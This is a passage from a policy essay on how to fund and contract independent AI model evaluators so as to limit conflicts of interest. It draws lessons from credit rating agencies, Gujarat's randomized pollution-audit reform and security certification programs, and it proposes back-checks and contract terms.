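In all of these remedies, the funder decides who does the work, whereas in most AI evaluations the developer decides and often pays as well. Credit rating agencies have worked that way for decades.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid an agency to rate how safe they were, an arrangement called the issuer-pays model. A bank that disliked a rating could try another agency, a practice that the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2021) calls "ratings shopping" and lists among the possible causes of inflated ratings. The chairman of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry into the crisis, said that Moody's revenue from rating complex products grew by 523% between 1998 and 2007 (HuffPost, *FCIC Testimony*). In 2006, Moody's gave its top rating to 9,029 mortgage securities,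 or about 36 every working day. The commission concluded that major firms and investors "blindly relied" on the agencies.

Besides the payment model, the Congressional Research Service mentions three possible causes: understaffing, outdated rating models and a market in which three agencies issued about 95% of outstanding ratings.

Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its bond ratings until 1974, when it began charging issuers, as Moody's already did. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after the switch. S&P was stricter than Moody's before it, but the difference disappeared afterwards. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that posed a greater conflict of interest because they had higher expected fees or weaker credit.

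Higher ratings aren't necessarily worse, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to those of agencies that investors paid. It interprets the optimism that Jiang and colleagues found as a sign that the ratings had become more informative. Both studies concern ordinary corporate bonds, which are much simpler than the mortgage products of 2006, so neither settles what caused the crisis.

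For AI evaluation, the studies suggest that ending developers' payments to evaluators could have a drawback. A developer that pays for a test has some reason to make it useful, and may give the evaluator more time and better access. A funder that pays instead should get the access terms in writing from the developer before hiring an evaluator.

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress told the SEC to study the problem and let it set up a system to assign rating agencies. According to the SEC, the purpose of such a system was to keep the issuer from choosing who rated a complex security. GAO's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2012) identified seven other ways to pay the agencies and found that nobody had implemented any of them. Among the comment letters to the SEC, slightly more opposed every alternative than supported the main proposal. Opponents objected that a new model would cost too much and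 replace one set of conflicts with another. Some of the models' designers told GAO they had little reason to work out the details, because regulators seemed unlikely to adopt the models. In December 2012, according to the law firm Orrick, the SEC recommended holding a roundtable. Nearly nine years later, the Congressional Research Service still described issuers as the agencies' usual customers.

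### The Gujarat experiment

Objections like these are hard to assess without a trial, and there has been one in pollution auditing. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. The plants hired and paid the auditors. The state's written rules for auditors were strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for filing false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit. A proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

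Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Of 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, they put 233 under new rules at random and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
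2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this could happen but not where.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

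Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old rules. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the back-checks found levels above it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, which was less likely to attract attention than an implausibly clean result.

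The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. Often the same auditors were honest under the new rules and dishonest under the old ones, which is a good reason for a funder to put more effort into setting its terms than into judging an evaluator's character.

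#### Which change did the work?

Nobody can tell from the experiment how much each change contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules after back-checkers had recently visited one of their clients in that group. This suggests that back-checks had an effect too, though the researchers call the evidence tentative.

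They also argue that each part depends on the others. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and work no differently. Without random assignment, auditors could still attract customers by being known as lenient. And an assigned auditor can't do proper work if the fee doesn't cover it. This seems right, so a funder that copies only the cheapest part shouldn't expect an 80% improvement.

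Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the effect might fade over a longer period, for example if back-checkers began colluding with auditors.

Gujarat adopted the approach statewide in 2015. 3ie's *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms* reports that the revised scheme assigns auditors at random, pays them a set fee and rechecks their work. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes software that assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the regulator can influence the choice, while the plants pay a fixed cost. Both organizations have an interest in how the reform is seen, since 3ie helped fund the experiment and the researchers who ran it are J-PAL affiliates. J-PAL gives accuracy figures for the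 trial but none for the statewide scheme.

#### What carries over to AI evaluation

Random assignment and central payment stop a company from choosing and paying its own auditor. They would reduce an evaluator's incentive to favor a developer in the hope of repeat business, but would not address a conflict of interest created by a military customer. An evaluator that sells exploits has the same interest in the result whichever developer's model it is assigned.

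Back-checks would help with both kinds of tie, since they can reveal errors whatever the motive. But deciding that a model has crossed a threshold is partly a judgment, unlike a pollution reading, which has a right answer. A funder can back-check scores fairly easily, and should have a separate reviewer assess the conclusion drawn from them.

Rotating auditors did not prevent false readings under the old rules in Gujarat. Audit firms had to give up a plant after three years, but auditors still falsified more than a quarter of their readings because plants could choose the next auditor too.

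### A pooled fund for AI evaluators

In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed a pooled fund to pay independent verification organizations, their term for licensed evaluators. The law would require AI companies to pay into it on a sliding scale. An administrator would hold the money and hire the evaluators, and neither the companies nor the evaluators would have a role in governing the fund.

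Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a plan. A committee with fixed terms and recusal rules would check the plans for competence and security before comparing prices. If several bidders qualified, it would rotate the work or hold a competition. A company could object to its evaluator because of a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications, but couldn't pick a replacement. The administrator would pay at agreed milestones, such as delivery of the evidence and the final report. It wouldn't see the findings, and evaluators couldn't earn more for a favorable result or for finding more failures.

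The money would go into five accounts:

- the evaluations themselves
- a protected reserve for repeat tests and incidents
- shared methods, training and grants for new evaluators
- public reporting
- administration and oversight

The reserve is especially useful, because neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto a repeat test.

Besides the fees, the scheme needs new legislation and several institutions that don't yet exist, including the administrator, a body to license evaluators and others to certify their staff. A voluntary version would be quicker to set up but weaker. Meta, for example, put $130 million over six years into a trust for the Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions. The trust separates the Board from Meta's management, but the Board still depends on Meta to replenish the trust.

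The main objection to a fund, which critics of the rating proposals would recognize, is that it moves the conflict instead of removing it. Whoever controls the fund can favor certain evaluators, and evaluators may learn what the committee likes. Kalkar and colleagues partly answer this with recusals, published rules and an outside audit. Speed is another problem. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at leading labs, which leaves little time for bids, appeals and a serious test. The administrator could reduce the delay by approving a group of evaluators in advance.

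The fund also deals mostly with developers' influence. Its committee would consider conflicts of interest when choosing an evaluator, but the proposal has no specific rule on evaluators that sell to offensive cyber customers. If a fund assigned browser tests at random among three exploit sellers, it would be independent of the developers, but whichever evaluator it chose would have a serious conflict of interest.

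I think there is a strong case for a pool where the law requires evaluation. Illinois will require annual third-party audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Kalkar and colleagues. If a law requires audits but lets developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors have a guaranteed market and a reason to be lenient, similar to the position the rating agencies were in.

A private funder doesn't need to wait for legislation, because it already pays the evaluator itself. Several funders could pool their money, agree on a list of qualified evaluators without serious ties, and choose from the list at random. If the list had only two or three names, choosing at random wouldn't achieve much, but the flat fee and the back-checks would still be useful.

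### Separating advice from assessment

An evaluator can also have a conflict of interest because it sells two services to the same client. Two American security programs restrict this. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for government use, relies on accredited private assessors. An assessor can either advise a cloud company on how to pass the assessment or conduct the assessment, but it can't do both for the same service. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program checks whether Pentagon contractors protect sensitive information. Under a Pentagon rule published in October 2024, people who helped a company prepare for a CMMC assessment can't take part in assessing it for three years.

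The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues argue that AI evaluators likewise shouldn't sell advice or fixes to the companies they evaluate. A firm like Irregular, which also develops defenses, would then have to choose, for each developer, between selling it defenses and testing its models.

A funder could reasonably adopt CMMC's three-year restriction, but it should write it into its own contract instead of citing CMMC or FedRAMP, because the Pentagon has been phasing in CMMC and FedRAMP began overhauling its process in 2025. The restriction should cover the whole firm and its affiliates, so that an evaluator can't avoid it by using different staff.

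These programs are less helpful for conflicts arising from the offensive market. In both, the company under assessment still chooses and pays its assessor. Their rules on advice also address assessors that provide two services to the same client, whereas an exploit seller's conflict comes from a different client. The contract terms below therefore include a separate clause on offensive buyers.

### Back-checking an evaluator's results

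Suppose five of the 50 task results an evaluator reports are wrong, and the funder asks another team to redo ten of the tasks, chosen at random. The chance that the evaluator's results for all ten are correct is 45/50 × 44/49 × … × 36/41, or about 31%, so the team has a 69% chance of finding at least one error. If it redoes 20, the chance is 93%.

| Wrong results out of 50 | Chance of finding at least one by redoing 10 | By redoing 20 |
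|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 36% | 64% |
| 5 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 | 92% | Over 99% |

Redoing ten of 50 results matches the 20% rate used in Gujarat. A check of that size is fairly likely to catch widespread errors but would probably miss one or two. It is a stronger deterrent for an evaluator that expects more contracts. If five of 50 results were wrong in each of three evaluations, redoing ten from each would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one error.

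A single wrong result can change the conclusion, so the funder should also redo the few results that put the model above or below the threshold. It should draw the random sample only after the evaluator has handed in its results and logs, so that the evaluator can't take more care with the tasks it knows will be checked.

The funder also has to decide what counts as a wrong result, because AI models can behave differently each time. If the evaluator reports six successes in ten attempts and the second team gets three, the difference could easily be chance. If the true success rate were about 50% for both teams, a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time. The second team should start by rescoring the original logs. Any disagreement there means someone misread or misapplied the scoring rule. The team should then rerun the task on the same model version, with enough attempts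 to detect a difference that would matter.

Ten attempts at each of 20 tasks would cost about $2,000 in computing at AISI's average price. Staff time will cost much more, and the developer has to keep the model version available.

The colleges that did the back-checks in Gujarat belonged to a different class of auditor and never competed for the same plants as the auditors they checked. A funder should look for similar independence in whoever checks an AI evaluation, because a rival evaluator might gain from finding mistakes and a firm with the same military customer might share the original evaluator's bias. A university team or an AI safety institute will often be a better choice.

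If the back-check finds a real error, the second team redoes all 50 results. Kalkar and colleagues would make the evaluator pay for extra testing when its conclusions lack support, and would pause new assignments after serious or repeated failures. Both measures are sensible, as long as the evaluator can see the evidence and reply. Scenarios still need review before testing, even with back-checks.

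### Terms for a private funder

Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't seek out a favorable auditor. A funder should likewise offer every evaluator the same terms. These terms are for evaluators who have already accepted the rules above on flaws, incidents and access.

1. **Payment.** The funder pays a flat fee that covers the full cost of the work. It pays 30% when the evaluator fixes the scenario list, 30% when it delivers complete logs, 30% on the final report and 10% after the back-check. The last payment depends on whether the scoring was accurate, never on whether the model looked safe or dangerous.
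2. **Disclosure updates.** The evaluator updates its list of ties before testing, before signing the report, and within five working days of any change. Changes include new bids, contract renewals and offers to buy the firm.
3. **Offensive buyers.** The evaluator keeps to the earlier bans on selling what it learns and on offensive work until the flaws are fixed. For a year after the report, the evaluator tells the funder before it accepts offensive work on the same capability.
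4. **Staff moves.** The hiring rule above becomes part of the contract, including its early notice of job talks, its recheck after a departure and, where the law allows, its one-year wait.
5. **Publication.** The evaluator publishes within 60 days of finishing, with its ties and the back-check result. The developer gets 14 days to request removals on agreed grounds. No customer, investor or funder can veto a finding or see it before the developer does.
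6. **Termination.** The funder can end the contract if the evaluator hides a tie, breaks the clause on offensive buyers or refuses a back-check. It can't do so because of an unwelcome finding. The evaluator hands over its logs, keeps payment for completed milestones and keeps its right to publish.

The percentages and deadlines are judgment calls. The flat fee matters more, because Gujarat's old prices show what can happen when a fee is too low for the work.

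### Terms for a government institute

A private funder can turn down an evaluator for almost any reason, but a government institute must treat bidders fairly and may have to defend its choice to a court or the Government Accountability Office. It therefore needs to publish its conflict rules before it sees the bids.

In the United States, FAR Subpart 9.5 has long required contracting officers to deal with significant conflicts before awarding a contract. It lets a senior official waive the rules in writing, and it requires any restriction on a contractor's future work to end at a set date or event. The UK's Procurement Act 2023 mainly covers conflicts among the people running the purchase, so a British institute can't rely on it to identify a bidder whose other customer wants a certain result. Lawyers should check the current text in either country.

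1. **Separate lots.** The institute buys task-writing, testing and judgment as three lots. The tender says which ties rule a bidder out of which lot, and every bidder answers the same questions.
2. **Disclosure updates.** The winner's plan for handling its conflicts becomes part of the contract. The winner reports changes within five working days, and the institute records what it checked and decided. A cleared ethics officer from a body with no offensive role examines classified ties.
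3. **Offensive buyers.** The private funder's clause applies, and it covers agencies of the institute's own government. The contract names every agency that will see unpublished results. An agency that runs offensive operations can't choose the evaluator or approve the findings.
4. **Staff moves.** The private funder's clause applies. Institute staff who wrote the tender or chose the winner also wait a year before joining that firm, where the law allows. Staff on loan from an intelligence agency don't judge results.
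5. **Publication.** The institute publishes a summary within 60 days. If it withholds material for security reasons, it gives the general reason and the number of findings affected, and a cleared reviewer without offensive ties states whether the missing material would change the conclusion.
6. **Termination.** The institute can remove a lot from a firm whose new conflict it can't manage, and pay for the work already done. It names a reserve bidder for each lot at the start, so that ending a contract doesn't also end the test. A waiver needs a senior official's signature and published reasons.

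### Applying the terms to the invented evaluator

The invented firm earns 60% of its revenue from a military cyber command that buys its exploits. Suppose its total revenue is $10 million a year and a funder offers it $300,000 for an evaluation. Losing the evaluation would cost the firm 3% of its revenue, while losing the command could cost it $6 million, 20 times as much. A funder can't realistically write a penalty large enough to offset that loss, so it can't leave the decision to the firm.

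A private funder would therefore split the work. The firm could write exploit tasks and explain why attacks failed, while an evaluator without offensive customers chose the scenarios, ran the tests and judged the results. The clause on offensive buyers would be the hardest for the firm to accept, because the firm would have to take its testers off the command's work, possibly for months. The funder could offer to pay two named people full-time for that period. If the firm replied that it couldn't spare them, or that the command had a right to see every flaw the firm's staff found, the funder would exclude the firm.

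The renewal due next year could fall during the test. The firm would report the start of talks within five working days, and the funder wouldn't need to change much, since it already treats the tie as serious. But if the command asked for a new clause giving it early advice on what AI models can do, the firm would have to refuse the clause or leave the evaluation.

A government institute would have a harder time if the command belonged to the same government. The command might be one of the institute's partners and could press the institute to hire a supplier the command already trusts. Under the published rules, the firm could bid for the task-writing lot but not for testing or judgment. If the firm protested that the rules shut out the most experienced bidders, the institute could point to its dated record and to the lot that remained open. An official who wanted to let the firm judge the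 results anyway would have to sign a waiver and explain it publicly.

The institute would also need a back-checker that doesn't sell to the command. If the only team with the right clearance sells to the command, another team could redo the unclassified tasks, and the institute could label the remaining results as unchecked.
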